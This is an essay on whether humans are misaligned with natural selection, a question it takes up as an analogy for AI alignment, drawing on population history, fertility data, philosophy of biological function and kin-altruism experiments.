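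This breeder wants pale moths, and their fitness measures how strongly he favours them. It would be odd to say he is trying to produce fit moths, since whatever he selected for would have the highest fitness by definition. Sotala argues that the arithmetic is the same when birds do the choosing, so in nature too, fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target. The targets are particular traits, and they change. Soot favoured dark moths, and cleaner air favoured pale ones again. Some bacteria make both a poison and its antidote, and they spread by killing their rivals. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes resources, so strains that don't make it take over. Strains that also lack the antidote then replace those, and making the poison becomes an advantage again.

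Frank offers some mathematical support for this. Fitness doesn't have to be a property that organisms have in advance. A researcher can calculate it afterwards from records of who descended from whom, and a population responding to its environment has no access to any fitness values.

On this view, humans mostly still do what selection favoured in them, which includes wanting children and looking after them. They also want many other things, and have long weighed children against them. Sotala cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Contraception made it easier to limit family size, but people already did so before they had it.

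One commenter thought Sotala had confused cause and effect. A breeder who prefers pale wings chooses which moths reproduce, but in the wild nobody has a preference, and a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction therefore explain why selection favours dark wings in one decade and pale wings in another. A second commenter noted that we can describe a changing target as a fixed one. For example, animals that evolve thick fur in the cold and thin fur in the heat have been under constant selection for "thick if cold, otherwise thin". Fitness could be the name of a rule of this kind that is far too complicated for any brain to contain.

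A third objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is taxing and dangerous, and asked why so few men donate sperm when some donors have hundreds of children. Sotala replied that sperm banks didn't exist when human desires evolved, so selection couldn't have produced a desire to use them.

That reply explains the behaviour well, but the men are still forgoing descendants. Sotala is right that selection for many separate traits gives us no reason to expect humans to want fitness. His critics are also right that fitness is what those traits have in common, and that without it their history would be a list of unrelated changes.

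Sotala later separated two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weak version, in which a behaviour that spread because of one effect will continue even if it stops having that effect, so an AI trained to do something in one setting may not do it in another. He rejects the strong version, in which humans now do things completely divorced from fitness, so we should expect a trained system to depart from its purpose until its behaviour is practically unrecognisable. His reason is that an ancient forager would recognise most modern motives. The commenter who had raised the point about causes answered that the weak version is enough to worry about. Curiosity and the fear of death are old, but they led people to eradicate smallpox, which no forager could have foreseen from watching people's behaviour.

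### More than one way to continue the pattern

Another commenter, replying to Grace, doubted that her question had an answer. Selection among animals has so far worked on genes made of DNA. If people one day replace their DNA with another molecule, we could say that they have failed, because what always spread was DNA, or equally that they have succeeded, because what always spread was hereditary information. Both descriptions fit the past, and neither is the correct one. Similarly, the sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the gaps grow by one.

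This is persuasive where the candidates have never diverged. DNA and inherited traits have nearly always been passed on together in animals, so we can't use the past to decide which of them to follow into a future where they separate. But a gene's share and the size of a population have diverged many times, as with the trees, and each time selection followed share. The past therefore rules out some answers about the target, though it doesn't settle every question.

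### Functions without intentions

Philosophers of biology face a related problem, which is how hearts can be for pumping blood when nobody designed them. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the best-known solution, the selected-effect theory, in which a trait's function is the effect that made it spread. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but pumping is their function because it is what helped our ancestors leave descendants. The theory also explains why a heart that can't pump is defective, whatever anyone intends.

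This standard comes from selection and doesn't require a mind, which seems to be what talk of misalignment needs, but it applies less neatly to people than to hearts. Okasha points out that functions belong to traits, while goals belong to the whole organism. A stag's antlers are for something, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. And a person who uses condoms may have no defective part.

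Okasha also observes that picking out "the" function of a trait is partly a matter of convention, since each effect in a chain leads to the next. Sexual desire leads to intercourse, which leads to conception and eventually to a grown child, and selection favoured desire because of the whole chain. A couple using condoms therefore fulfils the function of desire if we say it is intercourse, but not if we say it is conception.

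He discusses some plankton that rise and sink during the day, which keeps them at a steady brightness, as experimenters can show with lamps. The function of this behaviour is probably something correlated with brightness in nature, such as avoiding predators. Plankton that follow a lamp are behaving as they always have, in a place where doing so may no longer protect them. This is close to the human case, and calling the plankton misaligned would add little to the description.

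### Organisms as imaginary agents

Biologists often go further and describe a whole organism as if it were an agent trying to maximise its fitness. They may say, for example, that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she doesn't want to waste resources on them. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha examines when this is legitimate. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks that treating evolved organisms as agents is often justified, but that treating natural selection itself as one often causes confusion. Saying "Evolution wanted us to have more children" treats natural selection as an agent.

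An organism can be treated as an agent only if it has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one goal, its fitness. The fly with the sperm-killing chromosome only partly meets this condition. The same is true of an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasite that makes it climb a blade of grass every evening and cling to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. Most of the ant's behaviour helps it survive, but the climbing helps the fluke. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, in ants as in people, so the condition can't sharply separate organisms that count as agents from those that don't.

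Grafen's project tries to give this way of speaking a mathematical basis by connecting the equations of selection to the idea of an individual that maximises something. Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, are broadly sympathetic to its aims. Paternotte (2020) distinguishes whether selection tends to maximise something from whether it produces individuals who act as if they were maximising something. In his book, Okasha finds no theoretical guarantee that selection maximises fitness, so biologists have to check case by case whether organisms behave like maximisers.

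This lets us call humans misaligned without assuming that natural selection intends anything. We can model people as if they were maximising their fitness and see how well the model predicts what they do. Unlike the infected ant, a woman on the pill isn't being steered by a parasite, and her traits may all have evolved because they contributed to her ancestors' fitness. Yet a fitness maximiser with the means to raise children would probably not take the pill for life. If the model worked for foragers but fails for her, something has changed.

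### What is left of the word

TekhneMakre's concession in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* came with a distinction between two relations. In one, values-misalignment, an agent makes another agent that then acts against the first one's goals. Humans can't be misaligned with evolution in this sense, because evolution isn't an agent. TekhneMakre compares it to a program that searches for fast computer chip designs. The program optimises, in that it finds designs far better than chance would, but it has no preferences about the long-run future. Cannell replied that evolution is plainly an optimiser too, and that its direction, towards fitness, is its utility function (a ranking of outcomes from worse to better). But they mean different things by "utility function". A process can have a direction without preferring any outcome, and values-misalignment requires a preference that can be violated.

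TekhneMakre's other relation, selection-misalignment, doesn't require natural selection to intend anything, but whether humans fit it still depends on what selection was for. They fit it if selection was for a larger share of the gene pool, but much less clearly if it was for the traits on Sotala's list. For example, a mother who could have raised four children but stops at two and dotes on both is misaligned by the first standard and doing very well by the second. The first standard is better for explaining why human desires evolved, and the second is better for predicting what people will want tomorrow.

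## Does the growth of the human population show that evolution succeeded?

Cannell's main evidence that humans are aligned with fitness is the size of the human population. This is at best indirect evidence, because selection within a species favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool rather than their number of copies. But a species whose desires worked strongly against reproduction would struggle to grow, and humans now outnumber every other large animal that isn't farmed.

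### Eight billion people

Around 10,000 BC, when farming was beginning, the world had perhaps four million people, though estimates run from one million to ten million. It had 8.2 billion in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, and has about 8.3 billion in 2026. Perhaps 700,000 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans are alive today in total, so there are more than 10,000 people for each of them. Cannell's score of over 10,000 for humans, against 1 for a typical great ape species, is if anything too low.

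Humans gained some of that lead by hunting the other apes and clearing their forests. The lead is also recent, and 100,000 years ago humans probably didn't stand out from the other apes in number. Humans vary less genetically than chimpanzees do, which suggests that for much of the last million years our ancestors were no more numerous than theirs.

A commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* suggested measuring a species' success by its total body mass. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that humans account for about 36% of the mass of all mammals, livestock for 60% and wild mammals for only 4%. In a more detailed study of wild species, *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) put wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes and wild sea mammals at 40 million, compared with 390 million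 for humans and 630 million for livestock. Humans therefore outweigh all wild land mammals by nearly twenty to one. By Bar-On's figures, however, humans are only about 0.01% of the mass of all living things, and Antarctic krill, a small shrimp-like animal, weigh nearly as much in total as humans do.

### Why the population grew

| Period | World population | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
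| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | about 4 million to 230 million | 0.04% |
| AD 1 to 1800 | 230 million to 1 billion | 0.08% |
| 1800 to 1950 | 1 billion to 2.5 billion | 0.6% |
| 1950 to 2024 | 2.5 billion to 8.2 billion | 1.6% |

The growth rate rose about forty-fold, and evolved desires can't have changed enough in that time to explain the increase. Before the increase, each generation was only about 1% larger than the one before. A woman might have five or six children, but on average barely more than two can have reached adulthood.

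The biggest change was in how many children died. In 1755 Benjamin Franklin estimated that the population of the American colonies was doubling every 20 years. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) gives the assumptions behind this estimate as eight births per woman, with four of the children dying young. That left four children, twice the number needed to replace their parents.

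The economist Tom Vogl writes that debates about why mortality fell have centred on rising income and nutrition, public health, and medicine. Some of these explanations depend on parental love. Parents spend extra income on feeding their children and take babies to be vaccinated. If they were indifferent to their young, infants could still have died after vaccines were invented. Sewers depend on parental love much less, because they protect every child in a city and adults have reason to pay for them to avoid catching cholera themselves.

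Delventhal and Fernández-Villaverde (2024), in *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space*, found that a country is more likely to start its demographic transition when nearby countries have already started theirs. They reproduced the timing with a model in which improvements in production and medicine spread outwards from Britain, while parents choose how many children to have and how well to educate them. The model depends on parents caring about children, but technology is what spreads from country to country.

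The population boom took place in the gap, often decades long, between the fall in death rates and the fall in birth rates. World fertility peaked at 5.3 children per woman in 1963, according to World Bank figures that Dougan cites. At that fertility and today's child mortality, each generation would be nearly two and a half times the size of the last. Instead, people had smaller families, and Vogl lists falling mortality among the proposed reasons. This looks more like wanting a certain number of living children than wanting as many as possible. Evolved motives contributed to the boom by helping to keep children alive, but much of its size came from the delay before birth rates fell, which nobody intended.

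### Would a stronger drive have produced fewer people?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that people's supposedly misaligned drives led them to build industrial civilisation, and that the population explosion came with it. If people had put reproduction far ahead of everything else, they might never have industrialised, and there might be fewer of them today.

A commenter replied that nobody could properly define such a claim, let alone measure it. The number of babies people have now is easy to measure, and the commenter judged it "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum". The author conceded that the claim was the essay's most speculative argument, but argued that selection could have made humans more obsessed with babies or given them a higher sex drive and didn't, so a stronger drive must have had drawbacks. Someone with a weaker drive may have had more time to maintain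 a community and think about their surroundings, which helped their children survive.

The point about trade-offs is plausible, but it doesn't show that a moderate drive evolved because it led to industry. Such a drive could have evolved because parents with fewer, better-fed children had more grandchildren. Factories came far too late to affect which drives evolved. If a moderate drive did help to produce them, that was luck, and the billions of people who followed were a side effect.

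### From growth to decline

In its 2024 projection, the United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80% chance that the peak will come this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which have 28% of the world's people.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to peak much sooner, at about 9 billion around 2056. Their paper *Terra Incognita: The Economics of a Shrinking World*, circulated in August 2026, concludes that humanity is probably already below replacement level. "That has never happened before, not in wars or pandemics", they write in the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below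 the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they put the global replacement level near 2.2 children per woman, because child mortality is higher in poor countries, and that world fertility is now roughly at that level.

Their case rests partly on recent birth records. According to Aris, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The UN has also lowered its forecast for 2100 from 11.2 billion to 10.2 billion since 2015. An earlier peak therefore seems likelier than the UN's central projection implies, though any date is uncertain. A research digest by the investor Edward Conard describes work by Lo Piano and colleagues in which different choices of model gave anything from under 4 billion to over 15 billion people in 2075. (Why fertility is falling is a separate question. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No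 Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, blames modernity, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child expensive.)

A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children and their parents are still alive. The UN attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to this momentum. Dougan notes that annual births peaked at 146 million in 2012 and fell to 132 million by 2025, yet the population grew throughout. The number of people alive, which is roughly what Cannell counts, is therefore a poor measure of how much people are reproducing now.

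If replacement takes 2.1 children per woman and women have 1.5 on average, each generation is about 71% as large as the last (1.5 ÷ 2.1). The table starts from a peak of 9 billion people, with constant fertility and 30 years per generation.

| Children per woman | Each generation as a share of the last | After 300 years | After 600 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 1.9 billion | 410 million |
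| 1.5 | 71% | 310 million | 11 million |
| 1.0 | 48% | 5 million | 3,000 |

At 1.5 children per woman, the human population would fall to the current combined number of all other great apes in about 28 generations, or between eight and nine centuries. Nobody can know whether fertility will stay that low for so long, and natural selection or new technology might raise it.

Dougan makes a similar calculation and concludes that extinction is the only plausible outcome, but a fitted curve can't establish nearly that much. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) notes that earlier researchers who projected very low fertility did not report any projections ending in extinction. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn, more moderately, that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population, perhaps quickly, and that a small population could die out in a disaster that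 a larger one would survive.

Cannell refuses to count forecasts as evidence against him, which is reasonable for forecasts about the year 2600. He would also call a surviving population of a few million a partial success, and even at 1.5 children per woman, humans would stay above that for about seven centuries. But in a footnote he says that the human population has probably grown faster than that of any other species, and that humans are on course to be the most successful species ever "if current trends continue". Current trends no longer support that claim. Population growth has slowed from about 2% a year in the 1960s to less than 1% now, and birth rates have already fallen to levels that will end the growth.

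### The missing ruins

Cannell argues from the missing ruins of extinct intelligent species partly to get around observer selection, the problem that only survivors can observe some facts. Anyone who asks how often intelligent species fail belongs to one that hasn't failed yet, so, as Cannell admits, human survival so far is weak evidence about the failure rate. Looking for ruins seems to avoid this problem, because a later species could dig up the cities of one that had failed.

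We have found no ruins of civilisations built by other species, but we have found no living ones either. Suppose that, on a planet like Earth, an average of n other species would develop civilisation before humans did, and that a fraction f of them would then stop reproducing and die out. If these civilisations arise independently, the chance that none ever arises is e^(−n), whatever the value of f. The absence of both ruins and living civilisations therefore suggests that civilisation is rare, but it isn't evidence about how often civilisations die out in this way.

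Cannell could reply that an earlier success would have taken over the planet and prevented humans from evolving, so we could never have observed one. If we leave out those histories, the failure rate does matter:

P(no ruins) = e^(−nf)

If n is 3, the chance of finding no ruins is 74% when one civilisation in ten fails and 7% when nine in ten do. The missing ruins would then be good evidence for a low failure rate. If n is 0.01, the two chances are 99.9% and 99.1%, and the missing ruins are worth almost nothing. Since we know of only one species that has built cities in hundreds of millions of years of animal life, a small n seems likely. (Neanderthals left plenty of remains and are extinct, but small numbers and competition from modern humans are likelier explanations than a loss of interest in children.)

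Old ruins would also be hard to find. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank considered what an industrial civilisation would leave behind after millions of years. They looked mainly to chemical traces in sediment, because so little of the Earth's ancient surface survives. Our failure to find dinosaur cities is therefore weaker evidence that none existed than our failure to find elephant cities from the last hundred thousand years.

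Dougan draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. One explanation for this is a Great Filter, a barrier that stops life from spreading through the galaxy. Dougan proposes that the barrier is depopulation: any intelligent species eventually learns to save its infants and prevent births, and its population then dwindles. But we would also find no sign of other civilisations if intelligent life hardly ever evolved. Dougan and Cannell are both trying to estimate how often civilisations fail from a single example, humanity, whose population is still near its peak.

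### Cattle and turkeys

Livestock are the hardest case for anyone who judges success by numbers. Cattle alone weigh about 420 million tonnes, more than all of humanity. The commenter who proposed body mass as a measure acknowledged this, but said cattle are ahead only because people breed them for food. That is true, but the reason is irrelevant if success is judged only by the total. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627, while its domesticated descendants number about 1.5 billion. Measured by the number of gene copies, living on farms has been very successful.

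Breeders have given commercial turkeys such large breasts that the males can no longer mate properly, so farm workers inseminate the females by hand. Farmers raise hundreds of millions of these birds a year, and the turkeys' own desire to mate contributes almost nothing to that number. If farmers stopped breeding them, they would probably die out within a few years.

A farmer can double the size of a flock of turkeys, and so its score, without changing what the birds want. Humans manage their own reproduction, and there are eight billion people partly because of parents' desires and efforts. Human numbers are therefore better evidence about human motives than turkey numbers are about turkeys'. How much better depends on how much of the growth came from those desires and efforts and how much from sewers, fertiliser and birth rates that were slow to fall.

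## How many children could people have, how many do they want, and how many do they have?

Parents' desires helped the human population to grow, but it doesn't follow that people want as many children as they could have. The fitness shortfall therefore has two parts:

shortfall = (possible − wanted) + (wanted − achieved)

If people want far fewer children than they could have, that is evidence about their motives. But a low birth rate is weak evidence about motives if people end up with far fewer children than they want, because the cause is then money, health, the lack of a partner or some other obstacle.

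### The most a woman could have

Bongaarts (2015), in *Modeling the fertility impact of the proximate determinants*, works backwards from actual birth rates to a biological ceiling. His formula is:

TFR = Cm × Cc × Ci × Ca × TF

TFR is the total fertility rate, and TF is the ceiling. Each C is a number between 0 and 1 for one factor that lowers the number of births: time without a sexual partner (Cm), contraception (Cc), the infertile months after a birth (Ci) and abortion (Ca). In Niger, where women had 7.6 children on average in 2012, the four numbers were 0.88, 0.94, 0.59 and 0.96. Their product is about 0.47, and 7.6 ÷ 0.47 gives a ceiling of about 16. Contraception had little effect there. The infertile months after a birth lowered fertility most, because breastfeeding delays the return of ovulation and couples abstain from sex after a birth. In Colombia, contraception lowered fertility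 most, with a Cc of 0.40.

The average ceiling for 36 countries is 15.4 births per woman, almost the same as the 15.3 that Bongaarts and Robert Potter calculated in 1983. Estimates for individual countries range from 10.8 to 19.2. Bongaarts can't say how much of that variation comes from errors in the data, so the average is more reliable than any single country's estimate.

No known population comes close to an average of 15 births per woman. In Bongaarts's model, each birth takes up about 20 months of a woman's fertile life if she doesn't breastfeed, so 15 births would take about 25 years even without a pause between them.

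The Hutterites, a religious community who moved from Europe to North America in the late nineteenth century and rejected birth control, are the usual example of very high fertility. Ciganda and Todd (2024), in *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, give an average of 10.8 children per woman for 161 Hutterite marriages, with wives born between 1860 and 1914. The same calculation gives 7.7 for eighteenth-century Quebec and 5.7 for rural France. Part of the difference is probably because Hutterite women married at about 21 and French women at about 26. Ciganda and Todd count only marriages in which both spouses lived until the wife was 50, so the average for all Hutterite women must have been lower. Felt, Ridley and colleagues (1990), in *High Fertility of Old Colony Mennonites in Mexico*, found similarly high fertility in another group, with a median of 9.5 births among Mennonite women over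 45, compared with 10.4 for Hutterites.

Families of this size are still possible in a rich country. *Marital fertility* is the number of births a woman would have if she were married throughout her fertile years. It is 4.1 in the general American population, according to *Amish fertility in the United States*. Estimates for the Amish range from 7.1, based on the community's own registries, to 11.2 for speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch who live on farms without a telephone.

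Foragers had no modern contraceptives but still had fewer children than the Hutterites. *Habitat suitability and the genetic structure of human populations* cites a survey of hunter-gatherer groups in which total fertility ranged from 2.6 to 8.0, with a median of about 4.3. In *Is the Fertility of Agriculturalists Higher Than That of Nonagriculturalists?*, Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993) found a higher average of 5.6 for twelve foraging groups, perhaps because they excluded populations with a lot of infertility, which is often a sign of sexually transmitted disease. Individuals varied much more than groups. Among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, the median woman had seven births, but *Male Facial Appearance and Offspring Mortality in Two Traditional Societies* gives a range of 0 to 14.

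Many foragers also died too early to have as many children as they could have. Davison and Gurven (2021), in *Human uniqueness?*, estimate that only a third of hunter-gatherers live to the end of their reproductive years. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* reports that at least half of their children die before maturity. A forager woman with five births had ten fewer than Bongaarts's ceiling, but may still have done about as well as anyone could in her circumstances. For people with plenty of food and modern medicine, the Hutterite figure is a better guide to what is possible, because women have actually reached it.

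### The most a man could have

Moulay Ismael, emperor of Morocco from 1672 to 1727, is the standard example of how many children one man can father. Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat, reported in 1704 that the emperor had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. With a normal proportion of daughters, that makes about 1,171 children in 32 years. Some researchers thought this was biologically impossible. *The Case of Moulay Ismael* (Oberzaucher and Grammer, 2014) tested it with a simulation that tracked the women's cycles and pregnancies and allowed for miscarriages and child deaths. He would have needed to have sex an average of 0.83 to 1.63 times a day, depending on which of three conception models was used.

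The report could be true, but only under favourable assumptions. At exactly one attempt a day, the simulated emperor fathered about 310 to 1,390 children, and only one of the models reached 1,171. That model is based on conceptions from rape and from soldiers' short visits home during the world wars, and its originator suggested that rare or highly emotional sex might trigger ovulation. In the simulation, 65 to 110 women were enough to produce the maximum number of children. The other four hundred or so women would not have increased that number, though no other man could have children with them.

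These are counts of births, and many of the children didn't live to have children themselves. Busnot wrote that midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters as soon as they were born. Fath-Ali Shah, who ruled Iran in the early nineteenth century, had 260 recorded children, and according to *The offspring sex ratio at birth*, 159 of them died before he did.

Moulay Ismael's 1,171 children by 504 women average 2.3 per woman, less than half of what the wives in Ciganda and Todd's French villages had. A harem raises one man's total without raising the population's. Every child has one mother and one father, so where the sexes are equally numerous, men and women have the same number of children on average, even with harems and sperm banks. The most children people could have on average therefore depends on how many women can have.

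### What people want

Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children* reports that in a July 2025 poll, Americans gave an average of 2.7 as the ideal number of children. Two was the most common answer, at 40%, and only 4% said five or more. The average was 3.6 when Gallup first asked, in 1936.

However, Gallup asks about the ideal number for "a family", and someone can think three children ideal for a family while wanting none. Starkey (2022), in *"Ideal Family Size" Does Not Equal Desired Fertility*, makes this point against articles that use the poll to show that women have fewer children than they would like. (Starkey works for Population Connection, a group that campaigns against population growth and so has an interest in the point, but the wording of the question bears her out.)

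The Pew Research Center measures plans instead, by adding the number of children people already have to the number they intend to have. *U.S. adults in their 20s and 30s plan to have fewer children* (Hays, 2025) reports that this total fell from 2.3 in 2012 to 1.8 in 2023. American fertility is about 1.6, so Americans have either 1.1 or 0.2 fewer children than they want, depending on the survey question.

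Lazzari and Beaujouan (2026), in *Infertility and Unrealized Ideal Family Size*, used a question that falls between these two, about how many children the respondent personally would ideally have, or would have liked to have. They analysed answers from about 11,000 people aged 42 to 50 in ten countries in Europe and Latin America. Women's average ideal ranged from 2.19 in Austria to 2.65 in Moldova, and men's from 2.08 in Finland to 2.77 in Moldova. Few women of that age will have another child, so the answers are close to final.

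People in East Asia want similar numbers of children. In Japan's 2021 National Fertility Survey, married couples said their ideal was 2.25 children on average and planned to have 2.01. The UN Population Fund surveyed people in 14 countries, from South Korea to Nigeria, for its 2025 report *The Real Fertility Crisis*. Across those countries, people most often wanted two children, according to the fund's Eswatini office.

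But wanting about two children isn't universal. In Niger's 2012 Demographic and Health Survey, women's average ideal was about nine children and men's about eleven. On average, the women wanted more children than they were having, and not many fewer than the Hutterites had.

### What they have, and what stops them

In all ten of the countries that Lazzari and Beaujouan studied, the average woman had fewer than two children. The gap between ideal and actual ranged from 0.42 children in Czechia to 0.73 in the United Kingdom. Between a third and a half of women had fewer children than their ideal, while only 2% to 4% had more. (For men, the share with more was 2% to 6%.)

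People with two or three children were mostly content with that number. Most of the disappointment was among those with one child or none. In every country, at least 64% of childless women would ideally have had children, and in some countries nearly all of them would.

In 2019, Éva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer measured the gap another way, by comparing the number of children women in Europe and the United States planned when they were young with the number they eventually had. According to Lazzari and Beaujouan's summary, the gaps were largest in southern and German-speaking Europe and smallest in eastern Europe.

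In Austria, the gap between how many children women want and how many they have has widened. *Late fertility intentions increase over time in Austria* reports that women born in the 1950s wanted 2.01 children when they were in their mid-thirties and ended up with 0.14 fewer. Women born in 1970–74 wanted 1.86 and ended up with 0.24 fewer. Final family size therefore fell by 0.25 children, 0.15 because women wanted fewer and 0.10 because the gap widened. Many women had probably lowered their hopes by their mid-thirties, so the gap from their original plans may be larger.

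UNFPA (2025) puts more weight on obstacles. Its survey with the polling company YouGov covered about 14,000 people in countries that are home to 37% of the world's population (UN News 2025). About one in five expected not to have the number of children they wanted. Most of these people expected to have fewer than they wanted, and some expected to have more (UNFPA, *Fertility fallacy*). One in five is well below the third to a half of women that Lazzari and Beaujouan found, probably in part because UNFPA's respondents included younger people who still expected to have the number they wanted.

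Global Issues' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025) reports that 39% of respondents gave financial limitations as the main reason for having fewer children than they would like, more than gave any other reason. Insecure jobs and the cost of housing were other economic reasons. In European surveys, the most common reason is the lack of a suitable partner, according to *The Influence of Partnership Status on Fertility Intentions* (Sturm, Koops and Rutigliano, 2023). Infertility matters too. In Lazzari and Beaujouan's study, 32% of the women who had fewer children than their ideal had at some time tried for a year or more without conceiving, compared with 18% of the other women.

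Obstacles can also leave people with more children than they wanted. In the same UNFPA survey, GMA News reports, 32% of women had had an unintended pregnancy, 23% had been unable to have a child when they wanted one, and 13% had experienced both. Population Connection's *The "real fertility crisis"?* criticizes UNFPA's report for focusing too much on people who don't have the children they want and too little on those who have children against their will.

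Several things probably explain why a third of women can have unintended pregnancies while so few end up with more children than their ideal. The two surveys covered different countries. Some unintended pregnancies end in abortion, and others come earlier than planned. Parents may also raise their stated ideal after an unplanned child arrives, since few people like to say they have one child too many.

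### Splitting the shortfall

The table treats the Hutterites' 10.8 children as the maximum possible. It splits each group's shortfall from that number into two parts, one due to people wanting fewer children and the other due to people being unable to have as many as they want.

| Group | Wanted | Achieved | Share from wanting fewer | Share from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 42–50 in ten countries (Lazzari and Beaujouan) | 2.19 to 2.65 | under 2 | 92–95% | 5–8% |
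| United States, ideal for a family (Gallup) | 2.7 | 1.6 | 88% | 12% |
| United States, planned children (Hays) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 98% | 2% |
| Austrian women born 1970–74 | 1.86 | 1.62 | 97% | 3% |
| Niger, 2012 | about 9 | 7.6 | 56% | 44% |

For the American ideal, for example, the whole shortfall is 10.8 − 1.6 = 9.2 children. Wanting fewer accounts for 10.8 − 2.7 = 8.1 of them, or 88%, and obstacles account for the other 1.1. (The American rows are rough, because 1.6 describes current birth rates, not the completed families of the people who answered.)

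In countries with low fertility, nearly all of the shortfall between the children people could have and those they do have comes from not wanting more. In Niger, women want most of the children they could have. The shortfall there is much smaller, and obstacles account for nearly half of it. Wanting few children is therefore not a fixed feature of human motives, though it is now the norm in most of the rich world.

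The percentages depend on the ceiling, but only a very low ceiling would change the conclusion. With Bongaarts's ceiling of 15.4, wanting fewer children would account for an even larger share of the shortfall. With the lowest Amish estimate, about seven, that share would fall to 80% on Gallup's figures. Obstacles would account for half of the American shortfall only if the most children people could have were 3.8, and many ordinary American couples have raised more than that. By TekhneMakre's test, most people in these countries would obviously have reproduced more if they had been trying to.

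If women in the ten countries had their ideal number of children, fertility would rise from below replacement to slightly above it, and their populations would eventually stop shrinking. UNFPA therefore has good reason to care about the obstacles that prevent this. But removing all of them would close only a small share of the shortfall, because women would still have about eight fewer children each than Hutterite women had.

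### Wishes that adapt to circumstances

Obstacles often affect how many children people say they want, so the split can't fully separate wishes from obstacles. A couple who would love four children may say they want two because they don't think they could afford a bigger house. The table then counts the other two as unwanted, although the couple ruled them out because of housing prices.

People also revise their wishes later. Lazzari and Beaujouan warn that someone who hoped for three children and had one may later call one or two ideal. People who have been infertile seem less likely to do this, so a survey of 45-year-olds may record their disappointment but miss that of people who never found a partner or who put a career first. Asking people when they are young doesn't solve the problem, because their answers often reflect a general picture of family life rather than a plan. Small changes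 in wording can also matter. Brzozowska and Beaujouan (2020), in *Assessing Short-Term Fertility Intentions and Their Realisation*, found that inconsistent use of one question about wanting a child now made it harder to compare countries.

In Niger the bias may be in the opposite direction. A woman with eight children and little access to contraception may well call eight ideal even if she wanted fewer. If so, more of the shortfall comes from what she wants than her answer implies.

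It is hard to know how large these effects are, but in rich countries they would have to be very large to overturn the result. Even if Americans today want 3.6 children, as in Gallup's first poll, and have resigned themselves to fewer, wanting 3.6 children rather than 10.8 would still account for 78% of the shortfall.

### Births, fitness and other people's children

A bigger problem is that having as many children as possible may not maximize fitness. Davison and Gurven link foragers' high child mortality partly to a quantity-quality trade-off, in which parents who have more children can invest less in each. If having five children left the most descendants, wanting fewer would account for 68% of the American shortfall, based on Gallup's figures. If the optimum were two or three, people would already want about the right number, and obstacles would explain nearly all of any remaining shortfall.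 Finding the optimum requires data on grandchildren and later descendants, not just births.

Fitness is relative, so individual shortfalls also don't add up to a shortfall for everyone. If every woman raised ten children, none would gain an advantage over the others. The table shows how much one person could gain if everyone else kept having the same number of children as now.

Obstacles affect a person's share of the next generation more than the percentages suggest. If a woman wanted two children but couldn't have any, obstacles account for only 2 of the 10.8 children she might have had, or 19%. But in a country where the average is 1.6, two children would have given her a larger than average share of the next generation, and without them she has no offspring in it.

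## Do people favour their relatives as inclusive fitness predicts?

To help relatives as Hamilton's rule (r × B > C) predicts, people would have to judge accurately how closely they are related to each person and how many extra offspring their help would lead to. The behavioural evidence suggests that people are good at judging relatedness but much worse at judging the effect on offspring.

### Pain for money

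In *Kinship and altruism*, Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007) asked people to hold a sitting position against a wall, without a chair, for as long as they could bear it. The pain in the thighs rises steeply after about 100 seconds. The longer a participant lasted, the more money the researchers paid to one person named beforehand. In different trials this was the participant, a parent or sibling (relatedness ½), a grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew (¼), or a cousin (⅛). The relatives were aged 16 to 45 and didn't live with the participant. Participants didn't learn the purpose of the study until they had finished.

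In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned the recipient 40p for every 20 seconds they lasted. With differences in students' general endurance set aside, the recipient's identity accounted for 28% of the variation in times. Students lasted longest for themselves, and longer for parents and siblings than for the ¼ group. Their times for the ¼ group and cousins did not differ reliably, and the men lasted longer for cousins. A second experiment, with 40 London students, added a best friend and a children's charity as recipients. The recipient accounted for 22% of the variation, and students lasted about as long for a parent or sibling as for themselves. A third experiment tested rural Zulus in South Africa. According to BBC News' *Pain all relative, scientists say* (2007), people in every group endured more pain for closer relatives.

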